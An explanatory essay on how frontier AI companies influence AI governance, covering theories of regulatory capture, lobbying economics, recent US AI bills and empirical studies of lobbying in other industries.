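# How AI companies influence the governance of frontier AI, and why the governance field remains small

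## Frontier AI governance and the meaning of regulatory capture

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company rules that direct how people build and use AI. The frontier companies take part in that governance by lobbying legislators, paying for research, funding election campaigns and exchanging staff with governments. Much of this is ordinary, and some of it is useful, since developers know things about their models that nobody else does. The fear is that the companies will end up writing the rules that should restrain them. Economists and political scientists call that outcome regulatory capture, and they have argued for more than fifty years about how to recognise it.

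A second worry is that officials have little choice but to rely on the companies if few people outside them understand frontier AI well enough to draft a rule or check a safety claim.

### Who takes part, and what they are deciding

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier developers. Other interested parties include investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, suppliers of chips and cloud computing, firms that build products on other companies' models, and trade associations that lobby for many businesses. Their interests often conflict. For example, developers and the firms that deploy their models may each want legal duties to fall on the other.

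In government, legislators write statutes, which agencies turn into detailed rules and enforce. Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models and advise ministers. Universities, think tanks and campaign groups are outside both government and the companies. The campaign groups have varied interests. In September 2026 one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined a letter urging the US Senate to set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). The co-signers included the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risk, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. "Governance field" is a convenient name for everyone outside the companies' product and lobbying teams who researches, designs or promotes rules for frontier AI. In its widest sense it includes government staff and campaigners, and a count that leaves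 them out will be much smaller.

Most of what these people argue over comes down to a handful of decisions:

- whether someone outside the company tests a model before release, and what happens if it fails
- what developers must disclose about their models, their safety plans and their accidents
- who pays when a model does harm (liability)
- whether a developer needs official permission to release a model (licensing)
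- whether a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption)

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a testing regime, with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act amounts to licensing, because developers would need approval before each release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied mainly on disclosure. It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Proposals on preemption have changed fastest. In June, a bipartisan draft that Representative Lori Trahan had worked on proposed preempting state laws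 for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, her revised FRONTIER Act and both rival bills would leave stronger state laws in force.

### Influence, capture and a three-step test

Influence is any effect a company has on a policy decision, good or bad for the public. If a developer tells a government institute that a planned test measures the wrong thing, and the institute changes the test, the developer has influenced policy. The public benefits if the new test is better.

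Capture is narrower. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which regulation moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". From this they derive a test. Anyone alleging capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show it wrong;
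2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first step, defining the public interest, is unusually hard for frontier AI. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the public interest should come from repeated democratic majorities or from welfare economics, which adds up gains and losses across everyone affected. Writing for ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter suggested using the legislature's intent in passing the statute as a more practical standard. That can work in the European Union, which has an AI Act, but it helps little with US federal policy while the main frontier bills are still proposals. Specialists also do not agree on what such a statute should achieve. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*,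 by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, named 14 different goals.

In Carpenter and Moss's original test, the last step also requires proof of intent. They concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the more common error. Wei and colleagues' definition requires a bad outcome and industry influence, but not intent. This looser definition seems more practical for AI, since evidence of companies' motives is mostly in private messages, while meetings and amendments sometimes enter the public record. The accuser must still show that the company's action changed the result.

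### Why a rule that suits a company proves little

Showing who gained from a regulation is not enough to show capture, because every regulation redistributes income and a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll making this argument when they reject the method of George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 paper founded the modern theory of capture. Stigler wanted to deduce the true purpose of a law from its effects.

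Inferring regulatory capture from who benefits can lead to the wrong conclusion. In 1927, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. This benefited existing stations by leaving less room for rivals, and scholars commonly attribute the decision to the stations' quiet influence. But Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination of the history found essentially no evidence of capture, and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

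Mandatory audits of AI developers could follow the same pattern. The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate want them. A large developer that already pays for audits might want them too, perhaps because they would burden smaller competitors more. If Congress then required audits, both the developer and the campaign groups would get the policy they wanted.

Such cases lack a counterfactual, an estimate of what officials would have done had the company kept quiet. "Lobbying is observable; influence is not," as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Even the industry's gain can be unclear. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to replace a rule costing tens of billions of dollars with one costing billions. The industry is better off than under the first draft, but billions worse off than with no rule.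 The public may have lost nothing, if the first draft would have cost far more than it was worth. Similarly, companies' public opposition to a rule doesn't show that they had no influence over it, because they may already have blocked a stricter one.

### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture by how much damage it does. Under weak capture, industry pressure has made a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced.

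Moss and Carpenter express this as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs and *C* the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the rule is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some threshold *η*, which may be zero. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* is still at or above *η*, and strong if it is below. Suppose an AI audit law prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion, and the threshold is zero. If developers win the right to choose friendly auditors and this removes $2 billion of the benefit, the law still has a net benefit of $4 billion, so the capture is weak. An example of strong capture would be a licensing system that kept newcomers out and approved whatever the largest companies submitted, so that its costs exceeded its benefits.

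Under this definition, an agency could serve industry in everything it did and still be only weakly captured, as long as the public was better off overall. Carpenter's ProMarket essay instead uses "strong" to mean total capture, where industry in effect writes and carries out policy, so readers need to know which meaning an accusation relies on. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most agencies are at most weakly captured. If so, the usual remedy is to repair an agency rather than abolish it.

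### Money, information and culture

Material capture, the classic kind, works through self-interest. Officials may want campaign money or future jobs, or their agency may depend on the firms it oversees for funding. For example, a legislative aide might soften a liability clause in the hope of a job at a frontier AI company. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, doubted that researchers had ever convincingly shown this kind of capture, and pointed out that diffuse interests often do well while concentrated ones sometimes lose badly.

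Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how information capture arises in US rulemaking. The law requires an agency to consider everything outsiders submit and barely limits how much they can send. Well-funded parties keep sending letters, technical comments and petitions until poorer groups can no longer afford to read it all, and the agency hears mainly from those who remain. In AI, a developer might send a small testing office thousands of pages of results that its staff cannot check, until the office simply adopts the developer's own safety threshold. None of this requires bribes or favours, and Wagner argued that it can happen even when officials are honest and nobody plans to manipulate them. A test for capture that requires intent may therefore miss it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*,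 found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture in US AI policy, though comments are only one route.

Cultural capture shapes how officials see the world. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) traces it to people's tendency to lean towards the views of those they regard as their own group, those they look up to, and those they know socially. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau. When an executive mistook an employee of the bank regulator for one of the visiting team, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." In AI, an official who trained alongside a company's researchers might treat their view of a model's dangers as expertise and a consumer group's view as amateur worry.

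Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion. Engstrom thought it looked, on inspection, much like a marketplace of ideas in which some ideas win. Kwak accepted that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided an outcome. The concept remains unsettled. In *Cultural capture among regulators*, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) found seven different descriptions of it in 39 studies. Carpenter and Moss would count a change in officials' thinking as capture only if the change harmed the public and firms had intended to cause it. That test is sensible but hard to apply to an industry whose staff sincerely hold many of the views they promote.

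### No rule, a weak rule or a strict one

In Stigler's theory, established firms seek strict rules because these raise a barrier to entry that keeps new competitors out. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI still use "capture" in this sense, and some companies that make the accusation seem to be serving their own interests. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a scholarly version of the argument, Dickinson (2026) says that new AI statutes will tend to entrench incumbents because large technology firms gain a lot from badly designed rules, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Dickinson would rely on existing general law instead.

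Carpenter and Moss describe an opposite danger, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. They judge it probably more common now than the kind that creates entry barriers. Dickinson would guard against capture by passing no new AI law, but a company seeking corrosive capture would ask for the same thing. The details of a bill can help show which kind of capture is the greater risk. For example, a requirement that falls only on the largest developers, as the heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act were to, does little to keep small entrants out.

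Preemption can serve either purpose, and a banking case shows how hard it is to tell which. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit-card late fees that she said broke state law. During the lawsuit the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule classing late fees as "interest", which left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business because the state's rules were favourable. The Supreme Court ruled for the bank. Kwak, who recounts the case, criticises the regulator but does not call it proven capture, because freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper. Sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act argued similarly for uniform national AI standards over a patchwork of state laws.

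The risk of capture also depends on the form of regulation. Engstrom worried less about general rulemaking, where agencies must publish proposals and take comments, than about individual decisions and choices not to enforce, which few outsiders see. A regulator that approved frontier models one at a time would make many such individual decisions.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can identify when a company has reason to seek a weak or strict rule and when an official has reason to give way, but not whether either did so. Spending records show who paid, how much, and sometimes on which bill. They provide evidence for only half of the test's third step, because they record the action but not its effect.

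Testimony from interviews, hearings and news reports can reveal private meetings that appear in no filing, but its reliability depends on who is talking. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had recently created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would eventually come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

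Legislative histories come closest to showing influence. If a company objects to a clause in one draft and the clause is gone from the next, the sequence supports a causal claim, though researchers still have to rule out other objectors and ask whether the clause would have survived without the company's objection. To show capture, they must also defend the view that the public was better off with the clause. Headcounts of the governance field measure how many people are able to check what companies tell officials. A small number makes information capture easier but is not evidence that it has happened.

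## What economic theory predicts about industry influence

Economic theories of regulation treat a rule as something that people compete to obtain. They explain rules by who gains enough from them to pay for lobbying, and what officials get for agreeing to them. *Regulatory Capture*, Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of this literature, defines capture both widely and narrowly. In the wide definition, which Dickinson quotes, capture is the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. In the narrow definition, it is only the process through which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Most of the theory is about the wide kind, so it predicts influence that may or may not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

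### Why small groups organise

In *Collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry that condenses his 1965 book, Olson considers a farmer deciding whether to pay dues to a group that lobbies for a tariff. If the tariff passes, everyone who grows the crop gets the higher price, including those who paid nothing. One farmer's dues will almost never determine whether it passes, so a self-interested farmer keeps the money. If the other farmers reason the same way, there is no lobby.

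Free riding is less of a problem in small groups. If two identical firms share the benefit, each keeps half of what its lobbying wins, which may be reason enough to pay for it alone. With ten firms the share is a tenth, and with a million people it is a millionth. Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Medical associations, for example, offer members insurance and referrals. People who want to enter a closed industry almost never have such incentives.

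Olson assumes that people are self-interested and that members of a group want the same thing. His theory predicts that the few frontier AI developers will lobby readily where they agree, perhaps for limits on liability, while users and the founders of future companies will not. It predicts much less where the developers disagree. Olson also expected the member with the most to gain to contribute most of the resources while smaller members free-ride. That could describe the largest developer in a trade association, or equally a rich donor who funds AI policy research that benefits everyone.

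Large groups organise more often than the theory implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem* suggests that some contributors may have motives other than self-interest. People who campaign on AI because they fear a catastrophe are plausible examples.

### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* applied similar reasoning to legislation. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry that wants a rule has to supply them. Voters rarely resist, because learning about one policy takes more effort than it is worth to any one of them. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten determined opponents at the next election, and few voters would notice the refusals. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", though he allowed for exceptions such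 as heavy taxes on whiskey.

An industry may prefer rules to cash because cash attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry if refiners had not had to share it with new entrants. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

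The obvious parallel in AI is a licence to train or release frontier models. Stigler also expected industries to seek subsidies, price-fixing, help for products that complement their own and restrictions on substitutes. So a frontier developer might lobby for cheap electricity for data centres, or for restrictions on rival models that anyone can download.

The paper describes two limits on large firms' power to use regulation against small ones. First, small firms often do better in politics than in the market. The smallest oil refineries got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. Second, organised customers can resist regulation. Veterinarians obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to oppose it. Frontier developers sell to banks and software companies, which are at least as capable as farmers of opposing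 a rule that raises the price of AI.

Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Stigler expected looser limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three variables explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, for which road quality was not statistically significant. Stigler also tried to predict when states licensed 11 occupations from each occupation's size and its concentration in cities. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, although all nine had the expected sign, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

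Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' account of capture the most promising, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. A retrospective in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's paper. That criticism seems right, because the truck study shows only that rules tended to match interests, not that an industry generally acquires its own regulation.

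### Why industry does not take everything

In Stigler's account one group wins. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, asked how much it would win. Peltzman's regulator wants the largest possible political majority, *M*:

*M* = *n* · *f* − (*N* − *n*) · *h*

Here *N* is the number of voters and *n* the number who benefit from the rule. The net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator is *f*, and the net probability that a loser opposes the regulator is *h*. A larger transfer from losers to beneficiaries raises both *f* and *h*. The regulator stops increasing the transfer when the support gained from one more dollar equals the opposition it provokes, which happens before the industry gets everything it could. Applied to prices, the model predicts a regulated price between the competitive and monopoly levels, unless one side puts up no resistance.

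The model is about prices, not accidents, so applying it to AI safety requires replacing the price with the risk left with the public. It then predicts a compromise in which companies have some safety duties, but weaker ones than an attentive public would choose. It also predicts that these duties will tighten as more people care about the risk.

Peltzman's account of when politicians regulate gives conflicting predictions for frontier AI, which has few firms and is growing fast. An industry with a few competing firms is a poor target, because its prices already lie between the competitive and monopoly levels and politicians would gain little support by changing them. A fast-growing industry is a good target, because there is more to share out. Peltzman also expected regulation to lean towards consumers in good times.

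In Becker's (1983) *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, the groups that would pay for political favours also exert pressure, competing with the groups that want them. The outcome depends partly on deadweight cost, the value that a tax or subsidy destroys and nobody receives. As this cost grows, subsidised groups exert less pressure and taxpayers exert more, which gives useful rules a political advantage over wasteful ones. A licence that raised every business's AI costs and prevented no harm should therefore meet more resistance than a cheap disclosure rule that worked.

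Later evidence supports only part of this. Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* studied pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but the data did not support the idea that they adjust to each other's pressure. If that holds for AI, a developer's lobbying will not automatically prompt a matching effort from its opponents.

### A contest with numbers

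A simple contest model, of a type the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, shows how unequal stakes affect who wins and how much each side spends. Suppose a company wants to defeat a bill and a public coalition wants to pass it. The company would gain *V*₁ from winning and spends *x*₁, and the coalition would gain *V*₂ and spends *x*₂. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending.

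The company chooses *x*₁ to maximise *V*₁*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives *V*₁*x*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)², and the same step for the coalition gives *V*₂*x*₁ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)², so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The company therefore wins with probability *V*₁/(*V*₁ + *V*₂) and spends *V*₁²*V*₂/(*V*₁ + *V*₂)².

The figures in this table are illustrative. The company always has $1 billion at stake. The public may have much more at stake in total, but only the part it can turn into organised effort counts.

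| Stake the public mobilises | Company's chance of winning | Company spends | Public side spends | Company's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 99% | $9.8 million | $0.1 million | $980 million |
| $100 million | 91% | $83 million | $8 million | $826 million |
| $1 billion | 50% | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |

The company spends least when it is almost certain to win. A large lobbying budget may therefore mean that the company faces strong opposition, while a small one may mean that it is winning easily. *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy* (Coggins, 1992) found a similar pattern in a more elaborate model, where lobbying was most wasteful when opponents were evenly matched and least wasteful when they were very unequal.

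The company also benefits from obscurity, because its expected gain falls by $576 million when public attention raises the mobilised stake from $100 million to $1 billion. It would therefore spend heavily to keep the issue technical and dull. The model leaves out the possibility that the company's own spending attracts attention, which is one reason to look at the 2026 midterm results. It also assumes that a dollar is equally effective on both sides and that the bill either passes whole or fails, although much lobbying is about amendments.

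### Information from an interested party

Lobbyists also give officials information that the officials lack. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) reviews research on both this and the exchange of favours. The standard theory comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an expert with a known bias advises an official who cannot check the advice.

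Suppose a model's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows it. The official wants a rule exactly as strict as the risk, while the developer wants one that is 0.1 less strict. If the official believed exact figures, the developer would understate the risk by 0.1 every time, so the official won't believe them. But the developer can credibly report whether the risk is below or above 0.7, and the official then sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the developer wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers 0.35 when the risk is lower and 0.85 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

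This vague advice cuts the official's average squared error by nearly two-thirds compared with no advice. But if the developer wants a rule at least 0.25 below the official's choice, none of its messages are credible.

In this theory, a biased adviser makes policy less precise but doesn't systematically tilt it, as long as the official knows how large the bias is. This is a demanding assumption. An official who believes a self-interested developer is neutral will set rules that are too weak. Officials may also be unable to tell what the company has left out. Dickinson argues that even an agency with good engineers will not know how companies tune deployed models or weigh competing goals. He also argues that dominant firms can present their own internal practices as the industry's best practice. *Investing in Influence* models persuasion at several levels of government and predicts that it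 systematically moves policy away from what the majority wants.

The theory therefore predicts that AI companies' advice will be most useful where a government can test models itself, and most dangerous where officials neither test models nor understand what each company wants.

### Do AI companies ask for rules to keep rivals out?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. Stigler would have predicted that an established company would ask for licensing. But Altman also told the senators that new law should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models.

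An exemption for small developers might not last. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that a fixed threshold that covers only the most capable models today will later cover ordinary ones, including those of small firms that cannot afford to comply. Rules that may be worth having can also create barriers for small firms without anyone seeking them. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives the examples of US drug approval, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to close or merge.

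Ball nevertheless doubts that technology companies are the main danger. He says they have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. He worries more about groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A powerful central regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits on AI, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review its output. This also fits Stigler's theory, since established groups would be using regulation to restrict newcomers, in this case the AI companies.

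Ball offers little evidence for the claim about technology firms' past behaviour beyond a legal scholar's account of how Amazon grew within existing antitrust law. The claim also has at least one recent exception. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, which Dickinson cites, OpenAI recommended banning models from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. OpenAI gave security reasons, which may have been sincere, but a ban would also remove a rival.

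David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers. He added that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

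The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies to start-ups that build on Anthropic's models but not to rivals that train their own frontier models. Sacks showed at most that Anthropic had influence, which falls short of capture.

### When the companies ask to slow down together

Olson noted that a few firms can collude on prices for the same reason they can lobby together, provided that newcomers find it hard to enter the market. This is why agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under antitrust law, even when they are about safety. Ball thought that developers who shared safety research directly would risk an antitrust investigation, and recommended that they share it through an intermediary.

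In a September 2026 lawsuit, chatbot subscribers alleged that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies talk about safety, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

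A joint slowdown by AI companies could protect the public from dangerous models, protect the companies from expensive competition, or both. Public statements of support are consistent with either purpose, so the terms of an actual agreement would be better evidence. An agreement limited to test methods and dangerous capabilities would fit a safety motive, whereas terms on prices, or on the release of models that pose no particular danger, would look much more like a cartel. A voluntary slowdown also wouldn't stop companies outside it from catching up, so without a government barrier to entry, it would work badly as a plan to raise profits.

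### Telling the motives apart

A company that asks for regulation may think the rule will reduce danger. It may also want to burden its rivals, or it may expect regulation anyway and hope that a mild law will head off a harsh one. Dickinson describes legislators acting on this last motive. In 2018 California hurriedly passed a privacy law because a property developer was funding a ballot initiative that voters seemed likely to approve. Lobbyists and industry insiders supplied some of the law's language.

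These motives predict different behaviour once a bill has details. A sincere company should keep supporting the bill even if an amendment raises its own costs more than its competitors'. A company that wants to burden rivals should care most about who is covered, so it would resist exemptions for small developers. It would also press for requirements that match its own practices. A company trying to avoid something stricter should ask for a mild law when a harsh one might pass, and lose interest once the harsh one becomes unlikely. Motives can be mixed, and a company's staff may disagree.

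Altman's record doesn't fit any of them neatly. Licensing is already close to the strict end of regulation, so requesting it was an odd way to avoid something worse, although a general call for an agency commits a company to little until somebody drafts the bill. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If the aim had been to keep competitors out, OpenAI had more reason to want licences in 2025 than in 2023, because it faced more serious competition. The change is easier to explain if OpenAI no longer expected strict federal rules, but it would look the same if Altman had simply changed his mind.

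The law exempts companies below a revenue threshold, which is evidence against Anthropic having supported it to burden small rivals. It does cover large rivals, but OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks of roughly the kind it requires, so it probably gave Anthropic no great advantage over them. Anthropic had already published one too, so the law probably added little to its own burden, and its support is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. Support for a duty that clearly burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be much stronger evidence.

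## Experiments and statistical studies of lobbying in other industries

These theories are hard to test on AI companies. There are only a few frontier developers, and the main federal bills on frontier AI are still proposals, so there are very few decisions to compare. The most useful causal evidence comes from older industries, where hundreds of firms have lobbied on hundreds of laws and rules.

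### Why spending is a poor guide to influence

If legislators who take an industry's money tend to vote its way, the money may have changed their votes, or the industry may have given to people who already agreed with it. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that comparing recipients with non-recipients can also understate the money's influence. Donors may concentrate on wavering legislators. Even if the money wins some of them over, as a group they may support the industry no more than loyal allies who received nothing. Legislators may also help a potential donor in the hope of a first donation, and the comparison would miss that.

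Bigger firms lobby more, as Kim (2019) shows, but they also differ from small firms in many other ways that could explain their success, so the effect of lobbying is hard to isolate. Kim therefore studies what happens when politicians move between congressional committees. A move changes the value of a firm's connection to that politician, supposedly for reasons outside the firm's control. The method fails if firms can influence committee assignments. A randomised experiment avoids that assumption but requires persuading a political organisation to run one.

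### What donations and connections buy

Kalla and Broockman ran a randomized experiment in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. CREDO emailed the offices of 191 members of the US House of Representatives, all from one party, to request meetings with local CREDO members. Everyone it proposed to bring had donated to political campaigns. CREDO described them as "local campaign donors" in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" in its emails to the other 127. It did not say in either version which politicians had received the donations.

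Offices that saw the word "donors" were no more likely to offer a meeting (about 52% did, compared with 57% of the others), but they were more likely to send someone senior. The representative or the chief of staff took the meeting in 12.5% of the "donor" offices and 2.4% of the "constituent" offices. With the next rank of senior staff included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but their size is much less certain, because the 12.5% is eight meetings and the 2.4% is three.

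The experiment is good evidence of influence over officials' time, but it doesn't show why offices responded to the word "donor". They may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew more about the issue or cared more about it. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about policy, and none of capture. Only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

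A later experiment, by contrast, found no evidence that donors had greater access. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states. The two findings can both be true, because the law obliges officials to answer a records request but not to grant a meeting with a chief of staff.

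Companies can also hire people who already have access. Lobbyists who used to work in Congress often say that clients pay for their expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates expertise from connections by looking at lobbyists who once worked for a senator who then retires or loses an election. Such a lobbyist still knows as much about drug patents, but no longer has a former boss in the Senate. If clients pay only for expertise, the lobbyist's revenue shouldn't change.

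When a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. This estimate uses US lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 and compares these lobbyists with others whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, had stayed in office. Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped within six months of the senator's departure and was still about 20% down three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations, while former aides of senators on neither committee had no detectable loss. In the House, only ties to members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee clearly mattered.

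This is strong evidence that clients value connections to powerful people, although it rests on only 88 lobbyists who lost their connection to a senator. It doesn't show what the clients received in return. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues infer that firms expect favourable legislation, which is plausible, but firms could also be overpaying. The $182,000 figure counts the full value of contracts that each lobbyist shared with colleagues, so it doesn't measure lost salary.

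The study also covers only people who registered as lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10–20% when former congressional officials joined them without registering. Lists of registered lobbyists therefore probably understate how many connections an industry has bought.

### Does the richer side win?

Evidence on access would matter less if the side with more money usually lost anyway. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) tested this on 98 US policy issues. To get a sample of ordinary issues rather than the dramatic fights that newspapers report, the researchers drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosures, giving more weight to the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between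 1999 and 2002, grouped the participants on each issue into sides, 214 in total, and followed each issue for about four years.

Money predicted the results poorly. The researchers measured organisations' lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, assets, membership and hiring of former officials, and each had a correlation with success below 0.10. The richer side of an issue won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the measure of wealth. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

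Wealth predicts little about who wins partly because rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, and everyone on a side gets the same result. For example, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on calls paid for the whole campaign, but recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations to give it a more sympathetic public face. The tax survived, so the companies and the organisations they had recruited all lost.

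Opponents also respond to each other. When President Clinton proposed permanent normal trade relations with China, the House Democrats' vote-counting operation worked against it, while the White House, three former presidents and many businesses worked for it. In the contest model of the last section, two sides with equal stakes spend the same amount and each win half the time. A researcher who looked only at the results would conclude that money made no difference, although either side would certainly lose if it alone stopped spending.

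Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of lobbying success. A proposal has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, so its opponents need to stop it only once. They can also win by raising doubts about its effects. Support from committee chairs and senior department officials helped too. Companies may have won some of that support with money, in which case a weak correlation between wealth and success would understate the effect of money.

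A more serious limitation is that the sample includes only issues that some organisation was already lobbying on, so it leaves out proposals that nobody raised because defeat looked certain. It therefore would not show the influence of a company that had kept a subject off the agenda for a decade.

### How a tiny effect can pay well

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) estimates what lobbying was worth to those who paid for it, which Baumgartner and colleagues didn't do. It covers the US Congress of 2007–2008, when energy firms and associations spent about $608 million on lobbying.

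Kang studied individual policies because a policy can become law even if the bill that first contained it fails. Most earlier researchers had studied whole bills. For example, an extension of the solar energy tax credit first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the 2008 financial industry bailout. Kang followed 538 energy policies through 445 bills by comparing the wording of bill sections. Congress enacted 8.4% of the policies but only 1.1% of the bills.

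In the energy industry, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.054 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.415). Where opposing lobbies were both active, they cancelled out about a fifth of each other's effect, but even unopposed lobbying had little effect. The average return on lobbying was still between 137% and 152%, depending on the part of the industry.

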